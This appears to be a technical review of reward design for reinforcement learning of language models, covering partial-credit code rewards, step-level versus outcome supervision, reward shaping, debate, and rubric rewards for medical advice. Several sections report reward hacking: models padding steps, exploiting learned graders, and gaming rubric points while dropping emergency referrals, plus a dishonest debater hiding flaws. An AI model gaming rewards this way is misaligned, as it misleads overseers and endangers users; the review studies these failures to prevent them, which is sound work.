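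Suppose nine tests each have a pass rate of 90% and a tenth has a pass rate of 10%. One program passes the nine easy tests, and another passes the hard test and six easy ones. Scoring by the fraction of tests passed gives them 0.9 and 0.7. With α = 1, the nine easy tests have a combined weight of 0.41 and the hard test has a weight of 0.90, so the programs score 0.41 and 1.18.

VeRPO combines this score with a strict reward. The table shows results on contest problems from the website Codeforces. The model could make up to four attempts and saw the test results after each one.

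| Reward | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Strict pass with ordinary GRPO | 31.6% |
| Plain pass rate alone | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's strict reward alone | 34.7% |
| VeRPO's strict reward plus plain pass rate | 35.8% |
| VeRPO's strict reward plus weighted tests | 40.4% |

VeRPO scores nine points higher than ordinary GRPO. About three of those points come from no longer dividing by the standard deviation and from giving more reward for solving a problem in fewer attempts, neither of which involves partial credit. Giving partial credit with weighted tests adds almost six more points, while giving it by plain pass rate adds about one.

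These results conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they seem to. Both teams found that a plain pass rate alone did not reliably improve on a strict reward. When the model had only one attempt, as in Li's experiments, VeRPO's average gain over strict GRPO on six benchmarks was 1.26 points. Li's weighting of harder tests didn't help, but it used weights set in advance and had no separate reward for a full pass.

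For long tasks, a developer can base partial credit on known intermediate results. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) builds each task from a complete, correct set of data, which a program then corrupts in known ways. For instance, an agent might have to build a clean sales database from six months of messy shop records, and a program can compare the agent's files with the correct ones at every stage. The agent earns 1 point for a full pass and up to 0.25 for progress. No stage can earn a higher score than any earlier stage it depends on, so the agent can't get credit for later work by skipping the difficult beginning. Before accepting a task, the researchers also check that 14 ways of cheating all earn zero.

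After training with a strict reward, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 1 of 18 test tasks at least once in five attempts, the same as before training. With progress credit, it solved 2, which is weak evidence that progress credit leads to more complete solutions. The average score, which includes partial marks, rose from 0.25 to 0.29. When the agent instead earned credit at every turn for its current level of progress, not just for improvements, it more often ran out of space before submitting its work.

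Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favour an agent that never finishes a task over one that sometimes does. An agent that completes a task 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns an average reward of 0.125, while one that always gets 80% of the way earns 0.2.

### Partial credit as a warm-up

A developer can also start with partial credit and switch to full credit once some outputs pass every test. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen any solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

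Training with a strict reward, given only when a program passed every test, made no progress. With a pass-rate reward, the model passed more tests for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but almost no programs passed all of them. When training switched to the strict reward after this warm-up, the share of programs passing every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to almost 100%.

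The warm-up only had to get the model to write a correct program occasionally. Each step included 768 programs, so even a 0.5% success rate would have given the strict reward about four correct programs to reinforce.

On a harder family of puzzles, the same warm-up slightly raised the share of tests passed, but the model never wrote a program that passed them all. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in a simpler task. A model rewarded for producing text close to a target string reached an average reward of about 0.6 but never produced the exact string.

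The warm-up in Li's experiments probably made no difference because the problems were easier for the model. The model eventually solved about three-quarters of its training problems with either reward, so a shortage of full passes did not hold it back. Sun and colleagues found that a short warm-up made learning faster and smoother when the model already had a small chance of success, but faster learning does not necessarily lead to a better final model.

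### Finding full passes without partial credit

The simplest alternative is to sample more programs. If 1% of programs pass every test, a group of 8 has an 8% chance of containing at least one, a group of 32 has a 28% chance and a group of 128 has a 72% chance. But a larger group doesn't make each program more likely to pass, and sampling 128 programs takes 16 times as much compute as sampling 8. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found that groups of 16 did slightly worse than groups of 32. Groups of 64 did no better than groups of 32 and increased training time from 12 hours to about 20.5.

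A strict reward can provide no training signal when groups of sampled answers are very small. In a question-answering experiment in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), groups of four answers earned no exact-match reward over several hundred steps. Scoring answers by the words they shared with the correct answer provided a signal immediately, though an answer can share many of those words and still be wrong.

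A strict reward can work even when success is very rare. Before training, Qwen3 4B passed every test on 0.09% of its attempts at the contest problems in Fortran. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had another model read some faulty Fortran programs and write advice, which they added to the training prompts. With a strict reward and groups of 32 attempts, Qwen3 4B's score on a Fortran version of LiveCodeBench rose from about 0% to 15%, even without the advice in the benchmark prompts. The easiest problems probably supplied most of the first successes. Such advice addresses the same basic mistakes as SecureCodeRL's stages, without rewarding programs that don't work.

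Easier problems also produce more full passes, but a model may learn less from them. Training on short, simple exercises raised Qwen3 4B's score in Lua from 11% to 15%, while training on contest problems raised it to 23%. The contest problems didn't help two smaller models, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

The easier problems also have to require skills similar to those needed for the target problems. Sun and colleagues first trained a model on basic Manufactoria puzzles and then on one of two families of intermediate puzzles of about equal difficulty. Training on the family that involved matching patterns of colours prepared the model to master the target puzzles, which also involve finding patterns. After training on the other family, which treated the colours as digits of a number, the model made little progress on the target puzzles.

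Once a model has written a few correct programs, the developer can reuse them in training. Sun and colleagues saved correct programs and added up to three of them to later groups for the same puzzle. The sudden improvement came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests it had failed also brought the improvement forward, but made training less stable. *HPO* (2026) instead reduces the effect of the many failures in a group so that they don't outweigh a rare success, but it can't help when every program in the group fails.

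### Which reward to try first

The table assumes sound tests, since a weak suite distorts both full-credit and partial-credit rewards. In every case, the developer should judge the trained model by how often its programs pass every test on new problems, because the training reward can rise while the model gets no better at writing working programs.

| Situation | Reward to try first | Sign that it isn't working |
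|---|---|---|
| Many groups contain both full passes and failures | Strict pass | Pass@1 rises but pass@16 falls |
| Full passes are rare but do occur | Strict pass, with groups of about 32, advice in the prompt or related easier problems | Nearly all groups still score zero |
| The model never fully passes in about 100 attempts, but its programs pass different numbers of tests | Pass rate as a warm-up, then strict pass | The warm-up levels off without any full passes |
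| Most programs crash or pass no tests | Strict pass on easier problems, with advice about the language | Gains don't carry over to the target problems |
| The model passes the easy tests and misses a few hard ones | Strict pass plus extra credit for rarely passed tests | A strict run with the same settings does equally well |
| A long task has intermediate results that a program can check | Strict pass plus a small credit for progress | Progress scores rise but the model completes no more tasks |

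## Choosing between feedback on steps and feedback on results

A strict reward and a pass-rate reward are both forms of outcome supervision. Process supervision grades each step of a solution instead, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether it improves models.

### The first experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Working at DeepMind, they used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often human raters found at least one wrong step.

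One version of the model started with five worked examples in its prompt and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another trained to imitate solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision. Each version generated 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled only by their final answer, while a process reward model learns from labels on the steps.

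| Trained on | Chose by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own successful solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own successful solutions | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

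The kind of training made little difference to the final answers but a large difference to the reasoning. The last column is imprecise because it is based on only 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. In the first row, both raters found an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one rater did in 31.7%.

The two reward models did about equally well. The outcome reward model's predictions about steps matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where a wrong step is more likely to lead to a good result.

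A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels. The OpenAI team used GPT-4 and MATH, a harder set of problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first wrong step. Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so each label was likely to correct one of that model's mistakes. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the final process reward model got 78.2% of 500 test problems right. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

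The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison didn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with one of three kinds of label: the large model's judgement of each step, its judgement of the whole solution, or whether the final answer was correct. Step labels worked best with every amount of data. The large model's whole-solution labels came second, probably because it marked solutions as wrong when they reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

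The two studies are compatible. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and Lightman's results suggest that a few step labels are about as useful as many outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels produce a better grader for choosing among finished solutions. But they never used that grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their study leaves open whether a model trained against it would learn to reason or to exploit the grader's mistakes.

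### Where step labels come from

Human labels are expensive and still contain errors. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step that was incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the right solution. They discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too much or the problem was ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

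A cheaper method, described in *MM-PRM* (2025), is to let a model finish the solution several times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. This can take a lot of computing. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used 15 solutions per question and 8 continuations per step, or 1,200 continuations for a question with ten-step solutions. OmegaPRM, a method in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, reduces the computing by repeatedly halving the part of the solution that could contain the first error, so it can search a 64-step solution with about 6 checks.

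Continuations measure how likely the model is to succeed from a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. If the model can finish the solution from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step looks wrong. If the model corrects a wrong step 20% of the time and goes on to succeed, at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability 83%, so a rule that accepts any success would usually label the wrong step correct.

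A language model can also judge each step by reading it, but it may accept an error that sounds reasonable. In one of Lightman's problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The reward model accepted a solution in which the bags end up matching in 5 of 30 cases, one for each colour. Bob actually has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either, so the chance is 1/3 instead of 1/6.

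Results on ProcessBench, a test in which a grader must find the first wrong step or report that there is none, suggest that sampled labels are much worse than human ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 28.9 for a 7-billion-parameter grader trained on sampled labels and 56.5 for the same base model trained on Lightman's human labels. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 with only a prompt, but it is a much stronger model, so its lead doesn't show that prompting beats training in general. Still, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites an earlier finding that trained step graders coped poorly with problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than prompted models.

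### Turning step scores into one score

To choose between solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. The example below compares two solutions under four rules for combining scores.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
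| Correct, 60 steps at 0.98 each | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 58.8 |
| Wrong, 10 steps, one at 0.35 and nine at 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 9.3 |

The product ranks the wrong solution higher because 60 small doubts lower the score more than one large doubt does. The other three rules rank the correct solution higher, but the sum would also rank almost any long solution above a short one. The average can hide a fatal step. A 60-step solution with one step at 0.05 and the rest at 0.99 averages 0.974, slightly more than a sound ten-step solution with 0.97 on every step.

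Whether to use the product or the minimum depends on what a score of 0.98 means. If each step really has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the long solution has only a 30% chance of being correct, and the product correctly gives it a low score. If the reward model gives 0.98 to every step in which it detects no error, the product penalizes length and the minimum is the better guide. The minimum can mislead when the scores are accurate probabilities. It ranks a solution with twenty steps at 0.90 above a solution with nineteen at 0.99 and one at 0.88, although with independent errors the first would be correct 12% of the time and the second 73%.

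"Let's Verify Step by Step" found little difference between scoring a solution by the product of its step scores and scoring it by the minimum. Choosing solutions by the product gave correct answers to 78.2% of the problems, and choosing by the minimum gave 77.6%. The difference should be larger when solutions to the same problem vary greatly in length.

Training on the product can also give a much weaker learning signal than training on the number of correct steps. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) shows that if a model gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time, the signal from the product is only 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6%, as strong. Emadi suggests starting with the number of correct steps and shifting gradually to the product, much as a developer can train on a pass-rate reward before a strict one.

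### What went wrong when models trained on step scores

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. Its developers also tried process reward models, without success. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. They also expected a model to exploit any learned grader, and retraining the grader to keep up would have complicated the whole process.

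Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of this on adding up the rewards. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. If harmless steps earn positive rewards, a model can raise the sum by writing more of them.

In one example, a model wrote three steps of planning and then a six-step solution that contained errors. Summation gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six solution steps negative credit. Training this way therefore taught the model to plan without ever solving the problem.

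Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum:

credit for a step = lowest score in the answer, if the step comes no later than the lowest-scoring step

credit for a step = 0, if it comes after the lowest-scoring step

In practice they use a smooth version that gives low scores most of the weight. In the same example, every step then received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so padding no longer helps.

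Training with summed step scores collapsed almost at once. Models trained with the minimum step score did about as well as models trained on checked final answers, in 30% as many training steps. The best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also got 10% of its feedback from checked final answers, and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step doesn't remove the incentive to fool the grader. A model can keep that score high by writing only steps that are hard to fault, and Cheng and colleagues also saw answers shrink to a single step or to none. Checking the final answer helps, but in some runs that check accepted long, repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates. Even so, *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using a learned step grader as the main reward.

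In a small experiment, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without a learned grader. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched one in a reference solution, with a penalty for answers more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

| Reward | Right final answers | Sound reasoning, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
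| No further training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

In the paper's own results, rewarding only steps gave the most right answers but the least sound reasoning, although the abstract claims the opposite about the reasoning. The steps-only model's answers also differed most in length from the reference solutions, which suggests that the penalty didn't stop padding. The gain in right answers is hard to attribute to step feedback alone, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the final answer, so rewarding a match with that calculation partly rewards the result.

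### Rewarding progress

Another way to stop padding is to reward each step by how much it changes the model's chance of solving the problem. Suppose that chance starts at 50%. The first step raises it to 70%, the second raises it to 90%, and the third completes the solution. Another answer begins with the same first two steps, restates them five times, and then ends with a wrong result.

| Answer | Sum of the chances after each step | Sum of the changes |
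|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.7 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.6 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Padded and wrong | 0.7 + 0.9 + 5 × 0.9 + 0 = 6.1 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.5 |

Adding up the chance of success after each step makes a wrong answer padded with restatements look far better. Scoring each step by how much it changes that chance avoids this, because restatements earn nothing and an answer that fails loses all the credit it earned earlier.

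Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that such changes, which specialists call advantages, are safe to use as step rewards, because the best policy under them is also the best policy for the final result, whichever model's chances the developer measures. Rewarding the chances themselves carries no such guarantee. The choice of model still affects how informative the changes are. The chances barely fall after a mistake if the model can solve the problem from any starting point, and they don't rise after a useful step if it can never solve the problem. Setlur and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 to estimate the chances with a different model from the one in training.

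The example is a case of potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The developer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, such as an estimate of how promising a partial solution is. Each step then earns an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

extra reward = γ × Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before the step)

Here γ is the discount factor, which determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ = 1, the Φ terms for all states between the first and last cancel, and the extra rewards add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If Φ is zero at the last state, the total is −Φ(first state), which is the same for every answer to that problem. The extra rewards therefore can't change which policy is best.

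The result depends on four conditions:

1. Φ must depend only on the state. For a language model, the state can be the whole text so far, so this is easy to satisfy.
2. Φ must be zero whenever an answer ends, including when the model runs out of space.
3. The extra reward must use the same discount factor as the training.
4. Training must credit each step with the rewards that come after it, so that the model pays back what it earned from a state that Φ overrated.

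Under these conditions, Φ can be wrong without changing the goal, although a bad Φ may slow learning. The progress credit for long tasks in the section on code fails the second condition because an agent keeps the credit even if it doesn't finish the task, so the credit can favour an agent that never finishes.

Shaping can help only when training credits the steps separately. If the developer instead adds all the extra rewards to a single score for each answer, then with γ = 1 every answer in a GRPO group gains the same constant, and the comparison within the group removes it.

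### How much a final result reveals about the steps

Jia and colleagues also ask whether step labels contain anything that a learner couldn't infer from final results. A shopper with enough receipts can work out the price of each item from the totals alone, as long as the items appear in different combinations. Similarly, a learner can look for step rewards that add up to each solution's known total.

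They bound the error in judging a new policy from such inferred rewards. Up to a constant factor, it is at most:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| ÷ δ) ÷ n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions in the data, and |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers. δ is the chance that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old one reach a given situation and take a given step. Outcome data suffices "up to polynomial factors" in the sense that, if C stays fixed, doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as much data.

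Emadi reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Suppose a solution needs 100 correct steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. After a correct first step, it completes the other 99 only about once in 34,000 attempts. Nearly every attempt fails whether the first step was right or wrong, so a failure gives almost no evidence about that step. At 99% accuracy, the model would succeed 37% of the time after a correct first step, so results would be informative.

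Emadi's general model assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the evidence about an earlier one. With n solutions, results can then reveal errors only up to a certain distance from the end:

critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) ÷ ln(1/η)

Δ² measures how clearly a right and a wrong version of the step differ immediately afterwards. With a million solutions and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 if η is 0.7. If η is 0.9, doubling the number of solutions adds fewer than seven steps to the horizon. Sampling more attempts from the same point helps even less when those attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.2, five hundred attempts provide about as much information as five independent ones.

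| | Jia and colleagues | Emadi |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | Sum of the step rewards | Pass or fail, determined by the last state |
| Main assumption | The data covers the new policy's steps well | Evidence about a step fades at every later step |
| Data needed for longer solutions | Grows as a power of the length | Grows exponentially with the distance from the end |

Both theorems can be true, because coverage can get exponentially worse with length. Emadi gives this as the reason Jia's result doesn't apply to the long chains in *The Critical Horizon*. In a language model, for example, if the situation at each step is the whole text so far, the last step's situation includes every earlier step. Suppose the new policy chooses the right step 99% of the time and the old one 90%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.1 for one step but 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, for a whole solution of 100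 steps. Jia's bound still holds, but it then requires thousands of times as much data. Coverage stays manageable only if a short summary, such as the equation still to be solved, contains everything that matters for the next step.

Emadi's limit may be too pessimistic for a model with prior mathematical knowledge. The limit applies to a learner that can tell good steps from bad ones only by the final result. Uesato's outcome reward model seems to have detected many bad steps directly, although it had no step labels.

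When results reveal too little, a developer can check some intermediate points instead of every step. Emadi proves that spacing these checks evenly is best if evidence fades at a constant rate. A 200-step solution with a critical horizon of 32 needs at least six intermediate checks, about one every 29 steps.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One of Uesato's problems concerns a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use in two days? The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. Its answer, 12, is right, so a reward for the final answer reinforces the false statement along with the arithmetic.

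Some theory excludes, by definition, invalid steps that lead to correct answers. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines an incorrect step as one that always makes the final answer wrong. Under that definition, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 counts as a correct step because it gives the right answer, 1/4.

Lucky answers are more common when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 80% right, and a quarter of its right answers are guesses. A guess is much less likely to be right when the answer is a large number.

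Training on final answers alone doesn't seem to remove bad reasoning. When Uesato and colleagues applied it to the model that had imitated human solutions, the rate of wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, but the share of right answers with a wrong step went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change well within the noise.

Outcome rewards can teach a grader to find wrong steps. In a method called TIPS, Fan and colleagues trained language models to read a solution, think about it, label each step and predict whether the whole solution was correct. The reward was 1 if the overall prediction was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Training on 3,200 solutions raised one 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2.

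The improvement came through the model's written thoughts. A related model gained 13.9 points when it could reason before labelling, but only 0.7 when it had to give labels immediately. Fan and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on the information about the steps that the thoughts must contain:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the verdict before thinking − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the steps are known

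If the two verdicts are equally likely before the grader thinks, the first term is 1 bit. Subtracting 0.47 bits for a 10% error rate and 0.1 bits for remaining uncertainty would leave at least 0.43 bits. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can require up to 3.5 bits. The bound therefore explains why a grader would learn something about the steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the grader will locate the error.

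Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did learn to judge whole solutions without learning to judge their steps. As it got better at predicting whether a solution was correct, its ProcessBench score rose briefly and then fell. TIPS also helped less with records of agents' work, where it raised the three models' accuracy at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, in which case there may be no wrong step to find. TIPS trains graders, so its results don't show that a model rewarded for its own final answers will reason more soundly.

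Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning may be enough for a user who needs only a number, but not for a student who wants to learn the method. They also point to tasks where bad steps improve the measured result. For example, an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, the assistant gets no reward for changing users' preferences.

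### Flaws that nobody can locate

Process supervision assumes that somebody can recognize a wrong step. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how this assumption can fail in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. One system breaks its argument into steps, the other challenges the weakest, and they continue with smaller and smaller claims until the judge can settle one. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can give a long argument that must contain a flaw, although neither side knows where, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

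For example, quick tests can show that a huge number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. If the number is the product of two different primes, exactly one assertion is false. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but would have to factor the number to find the false assertion, and challenging one at random succeeds only one time in 1,000. Here the judge could run the quick test too, but most disputed questions have no such test.

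The judge can't accept a claim that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Step scores don't solve the problem either. A careful grader who doesn't know the factor would give each assertion a 99.9% chance of being true. The minimum of these scores is 0.999, which looks excellent, and their product is 0.37, but the chance that all 1,000 assertions are true is zero.

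Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with new debate rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that the estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be badly wrong, so it no longer has to find the flaw.

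If the estimate for each range is 99.9%, a prover who doesn't know the factor could argue that one is too low, but the difference is too small to win the debate. Together, the estimates leave the conclusion in doubt, so the judge has no reason to accept it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this way with about as much computing power as its opponent.

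The main assumption is that a true claim has a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts barely change the probability of its conclusion. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps isn't stable, even if every step is sound, because lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the conclusion's to 37%. An honest prover with only such a chain could fail to convince the judge, so the guarantee doesn't cover many arguments where a single error is fatal.

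## Combining rubric points into a training reward

To train a model on work that needs a judge, such as medical advice, a developer has to combine the judge's verdicts on the rubric points into a single reward. The method of combining them affects what the model learns, even when the criteria stay the same.

### The weighted sum

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the most common formula:

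reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

A language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, worded as mistakes the answer avoids, had a weight of 0.9.

On HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians, the best model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on a judge's overall rating without a rubric. The best model's reward was a single rating from 1 to 10 by a judge that read the whole rubric, not a weighted sum of the rubric points. Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weighted sums can be brittle, but the weighted sum is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

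Suppose someone with crushing chest pain asks what to do. The rubric has one essential criterion (tell the person to call an ambulance), two important ones, four optional ones and one pitfall. The weights of all eight add up to 4.5.

| Answer | Weight met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance, meets one important criterion and avoids the pitfall | 2.6 | 0.58 |
| Meets every criterion except the one about the ambulance | 3.5 | 0.78 |

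The second answer could lead to the person's death, yet it gets the higher reward. Training makes this worse because the model learns to earn easy points faster. If it meets each optional criterion 20% of the time and then learns to meet all four every time by adding stock sentences, its average reward rises by 4 × 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ 4.5, or 0.21. Raising how often it gives the ambulance advice from 50% to 60% adds only 0.02.

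### A model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on health questions with a weighted-sum reward. They ran GRPO for 300 steps with each of three random seeds.

The model received two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is its score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the lists used in training. Appropriateness is its score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. These criteria measure whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by clearly stating an emergency referral.

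Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. When the researchers retrained the small model and tested it every 50 steps, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these requires that the emergency referral not be too wordy or indirect.

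The researchers also found a way to predict the problem. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer can run this test on any rubric before training.

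The size of the decline depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced these scores, agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another. Appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28 when the judge came from the same family as the training judge. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both chose the untrained model's answer more often, one in 66% of the pairs it could decide and the other in 94%.

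### Grouping criteria that belong together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = total weight of the groups fully met ÷ total weight of all groups

A group's weight is the sum of the weights of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

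To see how grouping changes the incentive, suppose a group has weight W and four criteria, which the model meets independently with probabilities p₁ to p₄. The group contributes on average:

W × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If p₁ rises by a small amount d, the contribution rises by W × d × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. Improving one criterion therefore increases the contribution in proportion to the chance that the answer meets all the others in the group.

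Suppose the model meets three easy criteria 90% of the time and a vital one 10% of the time. With equal weights and additive scoring, improving any one of them by ten percentage points adds 2.5% of W to the average reward. With grouping, the same improvement adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.8% of W, for an easy criterion and 0.1 × 0.9³, or 7.3%, for the vital one, which is about nine times as much.

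Groups can still make up for one another. One training question came from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorted its 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

An answer that fails to send the user for urgent care can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. A veto on the emergency group would prevent this.

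### Other rewards that worked as well

The table shows the medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three seeds. All rewards use the same original criteria, though ProRubric rewrites each group as one description.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
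| Criteria grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with graded credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall rating from the full checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Regrouping alone raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, which is good evidence against the weighted sum. Shorter answers and heavier weights for critical criteria hardly helped.

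Graded credit, on a four-level scale for each group, and the single overall rating both did about as well as all-or-nothing groups, so the results don't show that all-or-nothing groups are the best alternative. The overall rating also needs no grouping and varied less between seeds. None of these rewards gives points for a criterion on its own. Even ProRubric doesn't multiply separate verdicts, because its judge reads a description of the whole group and gives one verdict.

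Putting all the rubric points into one group comes closest to a strict pass. This approach matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, probably because about two-thirds of the groups of sampled answers received identical rewards and so gave no training signal.

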